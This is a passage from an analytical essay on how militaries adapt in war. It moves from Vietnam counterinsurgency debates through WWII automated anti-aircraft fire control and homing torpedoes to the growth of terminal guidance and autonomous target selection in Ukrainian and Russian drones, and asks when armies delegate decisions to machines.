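Krepinevich also relied on PROVN, a 1966 study commissioned by the Army's chief of staff. It found deep problems in the effort to secure the countryside and concluded that the war had to be won in the villages, districts and provinces. Krepinevich and John Nagl, another officer and scholar, argue that the Army ignored a strategy in PROVN that could have worked. *Learning to Forget* contrasts their reading with later work by Dale Andrade and Andrew Birtle, who find that PROVN criticised parts of the war effort without rejecting Westmoreland's approach. Birtle argues that the study still expected American units to fight the enemy's large formations, and that Westmoreland adopted many of its proposals. A summary in Small Wars Journal says Birtle's article demolishes a caricature of the war that historians had built over 30 years.

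The military case for Westmoreland is that small garrisons can't protect a village when an enemy regiment is nearby. By 1965 North Vietnam was sending regular units south, and squads scattered among the villages would have been easy targets for them. Colonel Harry Summers went further and argued that the Army had paid too much attention to guerrillas and should have concentrated on cutting South Vietnam off from the North.

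Gentile (2008), in *Which “Ghosts” Should We Be Trying to Bury from Vietnam*, argues that the United States lost in Vietnam because the war was unwinnable, and that Westmoreland's approach was about as good as any other could have been. If he is right, the Army's failure to adapt its methods made little difference to the outcome.

Krepinevich is persuasive about the Army's habits but less so about what he thinks better habits would have achieved. The body count was a poor measure whichever of these writers is right. It drew attention away from the villages on Krepinevich's view, and from the supply routes on Summers's. If Gentile is right, American leaders might have realized sooner, with a better measure, that they should leave.

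### Who could afford to fail

Japan and the United States each took about two years to fix their problems at sea, although only Japan was in danger of ruin. Japan was losing the imports it needed to keep fighting. The United States lost lives and time to faulty torpedoes, but they never threatened the country because it was far from the enemy and had shipyards and aircraft carriers. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that greater danger does not necessarily make a military adapt faster.

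Britain reacted faster in the First World War than Japan did in the Second. Germany began sinking merchant ships without restriction in February 1917, and in April its submarines sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping, about three-quarters of what Japan lost in all of 1942. The British had tried hunting submarines, arming merchant ships and scattering them on different routes. The Strategy Bridge's *Death from Below, Salvation from Above* describes how they turned to convoys once the losses became unbearable. The British had a much clearer warning than Japan did, and a civilian government that could put pressure on its admirals.

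More than 58,000 Americans died in Vietnam and the United States failed to save its ally, but nobody invaded America or disbanded its army. The Army was therefore able to put the war behind it, and History News Network describes it as quite successful at avoiding deep thought about the war's implications. It then had to relearn much of counterinsurgency in Iraq. According to the book that Greenwald reviews, some colonels there changed their methods on their own about a year before General David Petraeus bypassed the bureaucracy to produce a new counterinsurgency manual. The manual came out in December 2006, 45 months after the invasion. A large country can survive this kind of delay. Russia likewise had enough men and territory to survive its failed attack on Kyiv in 2022 and change its methods afterwards.

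Heavier pressure would have helped some of these forces more than others. A force that lacks feedback should learn faster when it is losing more, because losses produce evidence. A senior commander can also respond to losses by overruling an obstructive office, as Nimitz did. But losses don't correct a misleading measure. An army that judges progress by counting bodies may respond to a setback by trying to count more. Losses also leave fewer resources for major remedies, as the Japanese found when they needed escorts for a fleet that was already being sunk.

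The same differences should affect how quickly a force at war delegates decisions to machines or stops doing so. A submarine captain who distrusted the magnetic exploder could disable it himself on his first day at sea, risking little more than a reprimand. Japan's escort fleet needed steel, shipyards, trained crews and the agreement of admirals who wanted other ships, and it took most of the war to build.

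## Automatic gun control and sensing in the Second World War

By the summer of 1944, anti-aircraft batteries on the south coast of England had machines that followed a target, predicted where it would be, pointed the gun and set off the shell at the right moment. Five years earlier, people did most of this work by hand. The records show what each machine replaced and, less exactly, how much difference it made.

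### Where to aim

The main target that summer was the V-1, a German flying bomb with a simple jet engine and an autopilot. Air Marshal Roderick Hill, who commanded Britain's air defences, wrote in his despatch in The London Gazette (1948) that it crossed the English coast at about 340 miles an hour and reached about 400 (640 km/h) over London. At that higher speed it covered 178 metres a second, so a shell that took ten seconds to reach it had to burst about 1.8 km ahead of where the bomb had been when the gun fired.

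The basic calculation is short:

predicted position = present position + velocity × time of flight

The shell's time of flight depends on the target's predicted position, which depends on the time of flight. A machine can solve this by feeding each answer back into the calculation until the time and position agree. Measurement errors are a bigger problem, because the machine has to calculate the target's velocity from changes in its measured position. Suppose two readings taken a second apart are each 5 metres out, in opposite directions. The calculated velocity is then wrong by 10 metres a second, and after a ten-second flight the shell is about 100 metres off. Taking the readings five seconds apart cuts the error to about 20 metres, but only if the target flew straight between them.

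V-1s flew at 2,000 to 3,000 feet, too high for light guns to hit easily but low enough to cross a heavy gun's field of view very quickly. A heavy gun one kilometre from a bomb's path had to swing at almost 9 degrees a second as the bomb passed. Hill found that crews aiming by hand did not have enough time.

### What each machine took over

In an older battery, two people turned handwheels to keep telescopes on the aircraft while others measured its range or height. Their readings went into a mechanical computer called a predictor (Americans called it a director). Some models needed extra operators to pass numbers from one part of the machine to another by matching pointers. Mindell (1996), in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, a history of automatic control, calls such operators "human servomechanisms". A servomechanism is a motor that measures its own error and moves until the error is zero.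 At the gun, crew members matched more pointers to aim the barrel. Another crew member set the time fuze, which exploded the shell after the predicted time of flight.

The American SCR-584 radar took over the tracking of aircraft. Its beam pointed slightly to one side of the antenna's centre line and rotated around that line 30 times a second. If the aircraft was on the line, the echo stayed equally strong throughout the rotation. Otherwise the echo was stronger on one side, and motors turned the antenna that way until the echo evened out. The radar could follow an aircraft to within a twentieth of a degree, or about 4 metres at 5 km. An operator still had to find the target and pick its echo, and in Army tests in 1942 an operator also matched a marker to the echo by hand to give the range.

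The M-9 predictor, developed at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, did the calculation with voltages. The physicist D. B. Parkinson was working there on a device that moved a pen across a chart when, in the spring of 1940, he dreamed that its control was mounted on an anti-aircraft gun that never missed. The M-9 was probably the cleverest machine in the chain, but it replaced hardly anybody, because mechanical predictors already did the same calculation. In its first tests it performed about as well as they did, or slightly worse. Its main advantage was that Western Electric, which made telephone equipment, had spare factories and could build it with less skilled workers.

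Motors on the gun then moved the barrel to the angles the predictor supplied, so the crew no longer turned handwheels. Britain's fixed 3.7-inch guns had these motors, but the mobile ones did not. The fixed guns needed a concrete base until Army engineers designed a steel platform that crews could lay quickly.

The last step was setting the fuze. A shell moving at 400 metres a second travels 40 metres in a tenth of a second, so a small error in the time setting could waste a well-aimed shot. Machines for setting time fuzes appeared in 1943. General Frederick Pile, who commanded Britain's anti-aircraft guns, reported in The London Gazette (1947) that later models raised a gun's rate of fire by over 250 per cent. The proximity fuze then removed the need to set a time. A tiny radio set in the shell's nose, it picked up its own signal reflected from the target and exploded the shell when the target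 was close.

| Step | Older method | Method by August 1944 | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Spotters and search radar | Much the same | Chose which aircraft to engage |
| Following it | Handwheels and telescopes | SCR-584 radar | Started the tracking, and took over if it failed |
| Predicting its position | Mechanical predictor | M-9 electrical predictor | Supervised the machine |
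| Pointing the gun | Handwheels | Motors | Loaded the gun |
| Timing the explosion | Time fuze set for each shot | Proximity fuze | Nothing |
| Opening fire | Order from an officer | Order from an officer | Gave the order, or withheld it |

The new equipment also gave people new work. A Bell Laboratories team that toured the batteries in July and August 1944 found that operators had to choose among radar, telescopes and an optical rangefinder, and that switching took too much concentration. They still needed the telescopes when a target was close to the horizon or to another aircraft. Bell had a rival radar to sell, so its engineers had a reason to find fault with the SCR-584, but Mindell also concludes that manual and automatic tracking were awkward to combine throughout the war.

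### The guns and the flying bombs

Germany launched the first few V-1s at London on 13 June 1944 and began heavy attacks two days later. Most of the heavy guns stood on the North Downs, a line of hills between London and the coast, with fighters in front of them and balloons on cables behind. In mid-July, Hill moved the guns to the coast. The RAF officer John Alexander, in *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'*, gives the official figures for the weeks before and after the move. The percentages are shares of all the bombs the defences observed.

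| | 12 June to 15 July | 15 July to 5 September |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs observed | 2,934 | 3,791 |
| Destroyed by guns | 261 (9%) | 1,198 (32%) |
| Destroyed by fighters | 924 (31%) | 847 (22%) |
| Destroyed by balloons | 55 (2%) | 176 (5%) |
| Reached London | 1,270 (43%) | 1,070 (28%) |

Before the move, the guns destroyed about 10 per cent of the bombs. In the seven weeks after it, they destroyed 17, 24, 27, 40, 55, 60 and 74 per cent of those they engaged each week. By August the fixed 3.7-inch guns needed 100 to 150 rounds to bring down each bomb, compared with 600 with the older fuzes and radars.

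The weekly figures somewhat overstate the improvement. Alexander describes the starting figure of 10 per cent in one place as a share of bombs engaged and in another as a share of bombs observed. The second is probably right, since it matches the 9 per cent in the table. If so, the total includes bombs that fighters had already shot down and bombs the guns never fired at. But the final figure is believable. On 28 August, 97 bombs approached England and fighters destroyed 13 of them over the sea. The guns brought down 65 of the remaining 84, or 77 per cent, and only four bombs reached London.

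### How much of this was automation?

The move itself helped the guns. On the Downs, Hill's rules had barred them from firing in very good weather, when fighters did better, and whenever a fighter chased a V-1 into their area. On the coast they had their own zone, from 10,000 yards out to sea to 5,000 yards inland, which a V-1 took about a minute and a half to cross. Their radars picked up fewer confusing echoes from the ground there. The gunners could also use proximity fuzes, which were too dangerous to fire over towns and villages.

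Hill made the decision on 13 July, after Geoffrey Ambler, a reserve officer on his staff who ran his family's textile mill in civilian life, argued for it. All the heavy guns were in action on the coast by dawn on 17 July. Hill's superior had suggested trying it on a short stretch of coast first, but Hill thought half-measures would be worse than useless. Because the heavy guns all moved together, nobody can compare new equipment on the Downs with old equipment on the coast during the same weeks.

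The timing helps a little to separate the causes. In the first week on the coast, the guns' share rose from about 10 to 17 per cent. It then more than quadrupled while the guns stayed where they were, so their location can't explain most of the later rise. Over those weeks crews received new radars, predictors and fuzes, but they also gained practice, and engineers who had designed the SCR-584 travelled from battery to battery to adjust the sets and train operators.

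The proximity fuze probably made the largest difference. One wartime analysis estimated that it was seven times as lethal against V-1s as the time fuze it replaced. The total saving in rounds was only four- to sixfold, so the fuze could account for nearly all of it, though it still depended on accurate aiming. Weapons that crews aimed by hand performed very poorly in the same campaign. The RAF Regiment's 20 mm guns fired an estimated 412,000 rounds and brought down seven bombs, or one for every 59,000 rounds. Their shells were much smaller and had to hit the bomb directly, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of automatic aiming.

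Mindell gives automation too much credit for the first month. He attributes 343 kills between 18 June and 17 July to "automated guns". But the SCR-584 and the improved predictors only began to arrive towards the end of June, according to Hill's despatch in The London Gazette, and the crews had to train before using them on any scale. Older equipment must have accounted for many of those kills, and probably most.

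The V-1 was also an unusually easy target for a predictor. The M-9 assumed that an aircraft would keep the same course and height, and bomber pilots had quickly learned to vary both. A V-1 had no pilot, so it flew straight on while shells burst around it. Hill also credits Allied air superiority, writing in The London Gazette that it let Britain keep adapting its defences with hardly any interference from German bombers. Earlier bombing had destroyed many of the transmitters that could have jammed the radars.

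The Germans could change where they launched the V-1, although they could not make it evade gunfire. From July they launched some V-1s from aircraft, and after losing their launching sites in France they relied on this method to attack from the North Sea. These bombs flew lower, often at about 1,000 feet, and the gunners had to watch for British bombers returning home. Between September and January the guns brought down 321 of the 576 bombs that got past the fighters and the Royal Navy, or 56 per cent. On Christmas Eve the Germans aimed at Manchester, far to the north of the guns, and thirty bombs crossed the coast with no defences in place to stop them.

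Britain took about two months to get from the first heavy attack to a defence that stopped most of the bombs. It could adapt that quickly because the machines already existed. Hill had been waiting for the new radars and predictors since February, and American engineers had begun work on them in 1940.

### A torpedo that found its own target

People still had to find targets for the guns. An American torpedo that entered combat in May 1943 automated part of that task too. The US Navy called it the Mark 24 mine to hide what it was, but it was better known as Fido.

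A submarine that saw an aircraft coming would usually dive. The aircrew could then only guess where it had gone and drop depth charges nearby. If they had the Fido torpedo, they dropped it close to where the submarine had disappeared. Fido circled underwater until its microphones picked up a propeller, then steered towards the side where the sound was louder. It could do this for about ten minutes. At 12 knots it was too slow to catch most submarines on the surface, but it was faster than a submerged one. In about 200 attacks on submarines, Fido sank 37.

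The gun system handled calculating and tracking on the ladder of delegated tasks. People chose the target and gave the order to fire, and the fuze only timed the explosion of a shell already on its way. The Fido torpedo is harder to place. If the crew had seen a submarine dive and no other vessel was about, they had already chosen the target, and the torpedo did something close to terminal guidance. But it homed on sound and couldn't tell a German propeller from an Allied one, and nobody could call it back once it was in the water. The crew therefore had to make sure before the drop that the only submarine in the area was an enemy.

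The German T5 homing torpedo went further by selecting its own target. German submarines began to use it widely in September 1943 against the warships that escorted convoys. A captain could fire it towards a group of escorts, and it would home on whichever propeller noise it detected best. A weapon that selects its own target can be deceived, and within weeks the Allies were towing noisemakers behind their ships to draw the T5 away, at much lower cost than that of a torpedo.

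People limited what both Fido and the guns could attack mainly by deciding where and when to use them. Hill banned fighters from the coastal gun zone, so almost anything that flew low and straight through it from France was a V-1. He and his staff had already settled much of the question of what to shoot at, so each decision to fire was quicker and safer.

### Old ideas and new money

Much of the science was older than the war. Mindell, in *Between Human and Machine*, traces it to four groups of American engineers between the wars, who worked on naval guns, on Sperry's gyroscopes and predictors, on telephone amplifiers at Bell and on calculating machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Navies had started to mechanise calculation before 1914 because they needed to hit moving ships. By 1937, the US Army was trying to connect radar to its predictors. The table shows when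 the main wartime programmes began and when their products first saw combat.

| System | Earlier work | Main programme began | First combat use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity fuze | British studies in the late 1930s | August 1940 | January 1943 |
| M-9 predictor | Mechanical predictors, telephone amplifiers | November 1940 | 1943 |
| SCR-584 radar | Army radar for guns and searchlights | November 1940 | Early 1944 |
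| Fido torpedo | Underwater microphones | December 1941 | May 1943 |

Engineers had made the calculation largely automatic during more than 20 years of peace and cheap experiments. Machines took over most of the tracking, gun-pointing and fuze-setting between 1940 and 1944. Some of this would have happened without the war as electronics improved. But the SCR-584 owed its accuracy to the cavity magnetron, a powerful British source of very short radio waves. Britain shared the invention with the United States in September 1940 because it was at war and needed American factories.

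The first three programmes in the table began more than a year before the United States entered the war. American engineers were responding to bombing in Europe and to a war they expected to join. This is better evidence that expecting a war can push a country to adapt than the American army's experience before 1917, when its officers watched the Western Front for years and learned little. The difference may be that civilian scientists were also watching the second war. In 1940 the government set up the National Defense Research Committee, which paid them to work on weapons without waiting for the services to ask. When Bell offered its predictor to the US Navy, the Navy was content with its own and declined, but the Army accepted.

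Once the Army was in a hurry, it bought what it could get soonest. In November 1941 it announced an order for 200 of Bell's predictors, although the prototype did not leave for testing until the day before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Officers told the research committee that they would feel obliged to buy a good supply even if the predictors were worse than the existing model. About a year later Bell had a new design, the T-15, which was roughly twice as accurate and produced a solution two to three times as fast. The Army never adopted it because the earlier Bell predictor, the M-9, was already in production.

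In 1943 Ivan Getting, who had led the design of the SCR-584, began work on a more ambitious design for the Navy, the Mark 56, which combined radar and predictor in a single system for ships. Early in 1945 he argued that people guess wrongly, panic in battle, react slowly and can't use all the information radar gives them. He was asking for higher priority for his own project at the time, and Mindell thinks much of the operators' trouble came from separate organisations designing separate parts. The Navy ranked projects by how soon they could deliver, so the Mark 56 fell behind and didn't reach the fleet until 1947.

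The gun system is a strong precedent for wartime delegation of the tasks it covered. Hand-aimed guns were failing, thousands of people were dying, and gunners could tell whether the new equipment worked by watching whether each bomb came down or flew on. It is a weak precedent for letting machines choose targets. A V-1 was loud, flew in a straight line and had a visible flame at the back, so an officer could recognise one in seconds and Britain had little reason to hand that choice to a machine. By contrast, no airman could follow a submarine underwater, and the US Navy had Fido doing so in action about 17 months after work on it began.

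## How adaptation in Ukraine and Russia turned into delegation

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, both armies used small drones mainly to watch the enemy and correct artillery fire. By late 2026 each had some drones that could find a vehicle and dive into it after losing all contact with their operators. Radio jamming drove much of the change. But the first countermeasures to jamming left pilots in full control, so the war helps test whether combat makes armies delegate decisions or only look for better equipment.

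| Change | When it spread | What prompted it | Adaptation cycle | What the operator stopped doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted strike drones | 2022–23 | Too few artillery shells | About a year | Nothing |
| New radio frequencies | 2023–25 | Jamming of the two usual bands | Weeks for one new band, a year or more for the full range | Nothing |
| Fibre-optic control | 2024–25 | Jamming of radio links in general | About two years | Nothing |
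| Terminal guidance | From 2024 | Jamming close to the target | At least two years | Steering the last few hundred metres |
| Search for targets | From 2025 | Lost links far from the operator | Not yet in general use | Picking the object to attack, on some flights |

The dates are approximate, and each cycle runs from when the problem became serious.

### Pilots against jammers

The most common strike drone of the war is the FPV (first-person view) drone, a small quadcopter that a pilot flies through video goggles and usually crashes into the target. In 2022 seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones. By 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, which draws on interviews with 38 soldiers, manufacturers and specialists from Ukraine and Australia. It attributes about 80 per cent of battlefield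 casualties to drones.

An ordinary FPV drone depends on two radio signals, one carrying the pilot's commands and the other the video. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies until the drone or the pilot can no longer pick out the signal. In 2023 most FPV drones used two bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz, so a jammer had little to cover. Pilots moved to other frequencies, and by 2025 their drones used a range from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. Many also switched to digital links that hop between frequencies. Jamming crews then needed far more equipment, and Molloy finds that they still left gaps along the front.

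Molloy measures the pace of innovation in weeks. That is right for a change of frequency, where a workshop can fit a different circuit board and test it the same day. Most of the other changes take longer, because an adaptation cycle ends only when a solution is in general use. The armies on the Western Front took between nine months and three years to make their main changes, and fibre-optic control and terminal guidance fall within that range. Engineers in Ukraine produce new versions much faster than anyone did in 1916, but getting them to a whole army still takes a long time.

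### How terminal guidance works

Russian units protect valuable vehicles with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers. A pilot can have a clear picture for most of the flight and lose it just before impact. With terminal guidance, the pilot selects the target before the drone comes within range of the jammer, and software steers it the rest of the way.

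CSIS watched a demonstration by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes a guidance module made up of a camera and a small computer. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a truck on the video and flips a switch, and a red square appears around the truck. One program then finds the truck in each new picture while another controls the motors. If the truck drifts to the left of the picture, the drone turns left. The SCR-584 radar followed aircraft on the same principle. Both programs run on board, so the drone keeps going if the radio link fails.

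With the VGI-9, another widely used Ukrainian system, the pilot can still adjust the aim while the link lasts, perhaps towards thinner armour. The VGI-9 also has a cruise control for crossing jammed areas on the way to the target. It holds the drone's height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area and the pilot can take over again.

Terminal guidance also helps when nobody is jamming. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds, during which a vehicle travelling at 80 km/h covers roughly 45 to 65 metres, so a pilot chasing it is steering towards where it used to be.

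This counts as tracking on the ladder of delegated tasks, because the pilot has already chosen the target and decided to attack it. If the link fails, he can no longer call off the attack when a civilian car pulls up or a soldier tries to surrender. A drone flying at 80 km/h covers 300 metres in about 13 seconds, so the period without control is usually short.

The idea was also old by 2022. Since the 1990s, the American Javelin anti-tank missile has steered itself to a target after its operator locks on, and the American company Skydio sold consumer drones that could follow athletes long before its military models reached Ukraine. The war brought similar guidance to drones cheap enough for an army to lose by the thousand.

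### Hit rates, costs and numbers

The best-known figures for terminal guidance come from CSIS, whose interviewees put the hit rate at 10 to 20 per cent without it and 70 to 80 per cent with it. People from several military organisations and companies agreed on these numbers, but some of the companies sell the guidance. A hit also means striking any part of a tank or trench, which may not destroy it.

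The benefit of guidance modules depends heavily on the pilot. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, reports that they raise the hit rate from 30–50 per cent to about 80 per cent. CSIS heard that highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 per cent without help, so War Room's starting figure may describe such pilots. The British defence institute RUSI, in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, so 20 to 40 per cent arrived. If the figure of about 80 per cent is right, the modules roughly double a good pilot's results and help a novice much more.

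That condition is very uncertain. None of these estimates comes from a trial in which similar pilots attacked similar targets with and without the module, and units may save their guided drones for clear days and large vehicles. Makers advertised modules that could hit vehicles moving at 64 or 80 km/h, but Euromaidan Press reported in 2025 that Ukraine's AI drones could not reliably hit moving targets.

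An army does not need to believe the makers to want the module, though, because it is so cheap. The Fourth Law's costs about $50 to $100. The cost of each hit is

cost per hit = (price of drone + price of module) ÷ hit rate

Suppose the drone costs $500 and the guidance module $100. An unguided drone that hits 15 per cent of the time costs about $3,300 per hit, while a guided one that hits 75 per cent of the time costs $800. The module pays for itself if it raises the hit rate to 18 per cent, before counting the pilots' time or the risk to them.

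Few drones could steer themselves to the target, however. According to CSIS, Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, when the country built nearly 2 million drones. The purchase equalled about 0.5 per cent of that output. In July 2025 the company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits, a figure that Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026) takes from Reuters. Those kits would equip about 0.7 per cent of the 4.5 million FPV drones that Molloy counts for 2025. The true share was higher because other companies also sold guidance, but most pilots were clearly still steering all the way to the target.

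Price can't explain such a low share. Some units may have found that the modules worked less well in fog or smoke, or against a moving truck, than in a demonstration. There was also another way to counter jamming.

### The fibre-optic alternative

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a hair-thin glass thread as it flies. The thread carries commands and video, so there is no radio link to jam. The pilot has a clear picture until impact and can switch targets or turn away at the last moment. Russian fibre-optic drones appeared at the front in the spring of 2024, and both sides used them widely in 2025.

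The Ukrainian and Russian armies both put a lot of effort into fibre-optic drones, whose whole purpose was to keep a pilot in control despite jamming. These drones spread in the same years that guidance modules went on sale for less than $100, which is evidence against the view, common among analysts, that jamming forces armies towards autonomy.

Fibre-optic cables have limits, however. The spool takes up weight that could have gone to explosives, and the cable can snag or break. In 2025 most spools held roughly 10 to 20 kilometres of cable, so they are no use to a drone that has to fly 60 kilometres, let alone 1,000. War Room reports that countermeasures to fibre-optic drones are already in development.

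Even at those distances, armies have found other ways to keep a person involved. Molloy describes drones that carry Ukrainian SIM cards so their operators can steer them over commercial mobile networks. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, reportedly accounts for up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. It flies parts of its route by itself, but CSIS found that operators mainly steered the final approach by hand, in one case to a target more than 1,250 kilometres away. Ukrainian officials would not explain how the operators stayed connected to the drone.

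Jamming forces an army to change how it controls its drones, and one of several options is to have a computer on the drone do the pilot's job. This option becomes more attractive as drones fly farther from their pilots and as pilots become harder to replace.

### Drones that search for targets themselves

The Russian V2U operates at ranges where cables stop working, and it can navigate, pick a target and attack without a link to an operator. Ukraine's Arms Monitor dates its first observed use to February 2025. Trench Art's *Russia's New V2U A.I. Drone Hunts Ukraine's Best Weapons* describes a propeller-driven drone about 1.2 metres across that flies for up to an hour at 60 km/h and carries a 2.9 kg warhead. Analysts who took apart crashed examples found many Chinese, Japanese and American components.

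Russia has added similar features to other drones. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed* traces this development from 2023, when Russian media claimed without real confirmation that the Lancet drone had AI features. Russian drones with guidance modules came into wide use in 2024. In June 2025 Ukrainians confirmed the first combat use of a Shahed, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design, with a camera and an AI module. Frontliner also says the V2U coordinates dozens of drones in a swarm, but this is much harder to establish from wreckage than the presence of a camera and a processor.

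On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Analysis of the wreckage showed that the drone had used an AI system to select its target, according to LB.ua's *Development Can No Longer Be Stopped* (2026).

Ukraine's nearest equivalent is the Hornet, made by Perennial Autonomy, the company of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. According to The Insider's *General AI* (2026), the drone's software compares camera images with stored images of military equipment and uses clues such as tracks, black military licence plates and the V and Z markings on Russian vehicles. It ranks the possible targets and proposes them to an operator, who confirms one. If the link fails, the drone selects a target and attacks it on its own, so jamming can remove the operator from the decision. A Hornet costs $10,000 to $11,000, as much as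 about 20 FPV drones at $500 each.

That seems to conflict with Ukraine's rules. The defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stage, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026). Perhaps operators approve an area or a type of target before launch and the ministry accepts that as verification, or perhaps units use the drone as it was built. Ukraine has no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons that would settle the question.

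In a mid-2024 trial near the town of Chasiv Yar, Ukrainian forces reportedly launched ten quadcopters in a "Terminator mode", with no video and no way to call them back. The drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told *New Scientist* that people who later inspected the area with other drones found a couple of dead Russian soldiers and a damaged truck. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the report as unconfirmed, and UNITED24 Media notes that Kokhanovskyy's account is the only evidence for it. If the account is true, Ukraine had the necessary technology in mid-2024 but did not put it into general use.

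| System | Date | Status | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian guidance modules | From 2024 | In use at the front | Interviews and a demonstration |
| "Terminator" quadcopters | Mid-2024 | One trial, unconfirmed | One engineer's account |
| V2U | From February 2025 | In use, numbers unknown | Recovered drones |
| Shahed with AI module | June 2025 | In use | Confirmed combat use |
| Hornet | 2026 | In use, but unclear how often it attacks without approval | Press report |
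| Molniya that selects its target | July 2026 | In use | Analysis of wreckage |
| Quadcopter that flies a whole mission alone | Not yet | Maker's plan | The Fourth Law's road map |

Soldiers and developers describe less autonomy than the headlines suggest. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* (2026), one developer of drones for Ukraine's National Guard said that both sides could already build fully autonomous weapons but seldom used them, and expected that to change within 18 months. Another said that existing weapons were autonomous only in single tasks, such as tracking and terminal guidance.

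By the autumn of 2026, public statements about AI in the war had become more urgent. In September President Volodymyr Zelenskyy told the United Nations that the war should end before AI starts making battlefield decisions, which he thought could happen as soon as 2027, according to RBC-Ukraine's *AI May Start Taking Decisions in the War Next Year* (2026). In October NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reported that both countries were using AI-powered drones and repeated his warning. The same month, a soldier quoted in Radio Svoboda's *Found It, Hit It* (Kuzakov and Martyshchenko, 2026) said that a pilot might not even see a target that the AI had spotted from a kilometre away and marked with a square.

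Zelenskyy had a reason to stress the danger, since he was asking other governments to help end the war, but his timing broadly fits the other evidence. A few weapons had already selected their own targets by September 2026, though McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, found that such weapons did not yet dominate the battlefield. The soldier's remark suggests a subtler change, in which software does most of the work of choosing a target even though a pilot formally makes the choice by approving a square around something he can't make out.

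### Scarce people and short reaction times

Lost links between drones and their operators best explain the adoption of terminal guidance. The shortage of people may matter more for the later steps, because connecting a drone by cable doesn't reduce the number of people needed.

Ukrainian front-line units are often at only 50 to 60 per cent of full strength, according to *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026). About 200,000 troops are absent without leave, and analysts put the total shortfall at 300,000. In some sectors a dozen soldiers hold five to ten kilometres of front.

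A shortage of infantry does not by itself lead an army to delegate decisions to machines. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered every machine remotely. Such attacks spare infantry but require many operators. Russia has noticed this, and its Rubicon units hunt Ukrainian drone crews, according to Forces News' *Ukraine can't concentrate forces due to Russia's developed precision warfare strategy* (2026).

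Terminal guidance eases the shortage by making pilots quicker to train. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the automatic features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas flying an FPV drone by hand takes far more practice. But each pilot still flies only one drone at a time. To fly more drones with the same number of people, an army needs drones that can reach an area and search it without constant attention. A shortage of operators is therefore a reason to give drones more autonomy than jamming alone would require, at least in principle. So far the evidence for this comes mostly from companies' plans. One company, The Fourth Law, wants pilots to launch a drone, mark a point on a map and leave the rest to the machine.

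Speed matters most in air defence. Ukraine uses small interceptor drones against Shaheds because missiles cost much more. An interceptor's pilot has only moments to line up with a fast-moving target. UNITED24 Media reports success rates of up to 95 per cent for AI-assisted interceptors. The Insider reports that Ukraine's overall interception rate for Shaheds rose from 83 to 91 per cent in six months, so the share getting through fell by almost half. Ukraine was also adding interceptors and improving its air defences in other ways, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to AI.

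In both cases the machine gains control for a few seconds at the end of a flight. The AI risk argument is usually about a larger handover, in which commanders can no longer follow the battle and let machines run it. The history of these drones offers little evidence for that. Danylo Tsvok, who heads Ukraine's defence AI centre, told AP in April 2026 that the aim was efficiency on the battlefield, not "100% autonomy".

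### How Ukraine shortened the cycle

Skydio's first drones in Ukraine illustrate the problem that Russian jamming posed for the country's engineers. The company had designed its X2 to American military requirements from the early 2010s, when US forces were fighting opponents who could barely jam anything. Skydio's team had warned that the X2's fixed frequencies were a weakness, and Russian jamming confirmed this in 2022. The company then made more than 30 visits to Ukraine in two years and built a new model that could resist jamming and navigate without GPS.

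Ukrainian companies hear from pilots directly, without making the trip, and some train their software on video from the front. By August 2026 the defence ministry had given companies access to a platform with about 5 million labelled images, most of them from its own battlefield network. Many firms start from free software, which saves them months of work. War Room describes how volunteer groups such as Victory Drones also worked to bring down the cost of terminal guidance.

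Buying has also become faster. Brigades earn points for strikes proven on video and spend them on drones, ground robots and jammers in a state-run online shop, Brave1 Market. Its head, Andrii Hrytseniuk, told The Washington Times (2025) that contracts used to take months and now take about two weeks. By October 2025, 130 brigades had access. These brigades use what they buy and find out within days whether they spent their points well, while officers who buy weapons in peacetime rarely have to use them.

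This arrangement could spread delegation without anyone deciding on it as a policy. A brigade that wants more points will buy whatever raises its hit rate, which may be a drone that finds its own targets. Ministers could slow this by changing what the shop sells or what earns points, and Hrytseniuk says units respond quickly when the rewards change.

Points are a measure of effectiveness, with some of the faults of the body count in Vietnam. Video makes false claims harder than they were then. But Ukraine's defence minister at the time, Mykhailo Fedorov, set a target of more than 200 Russian casualties for every square kilometre Russia captured, a level at which he thought Russia could no longer advance. General Westmoreland looked for a similar threshold in Vietnam. Russia was still attacking in the Donetsk region in February 2026, when by Fedorov's count it was losing 156 soldiers per square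 kilometre.

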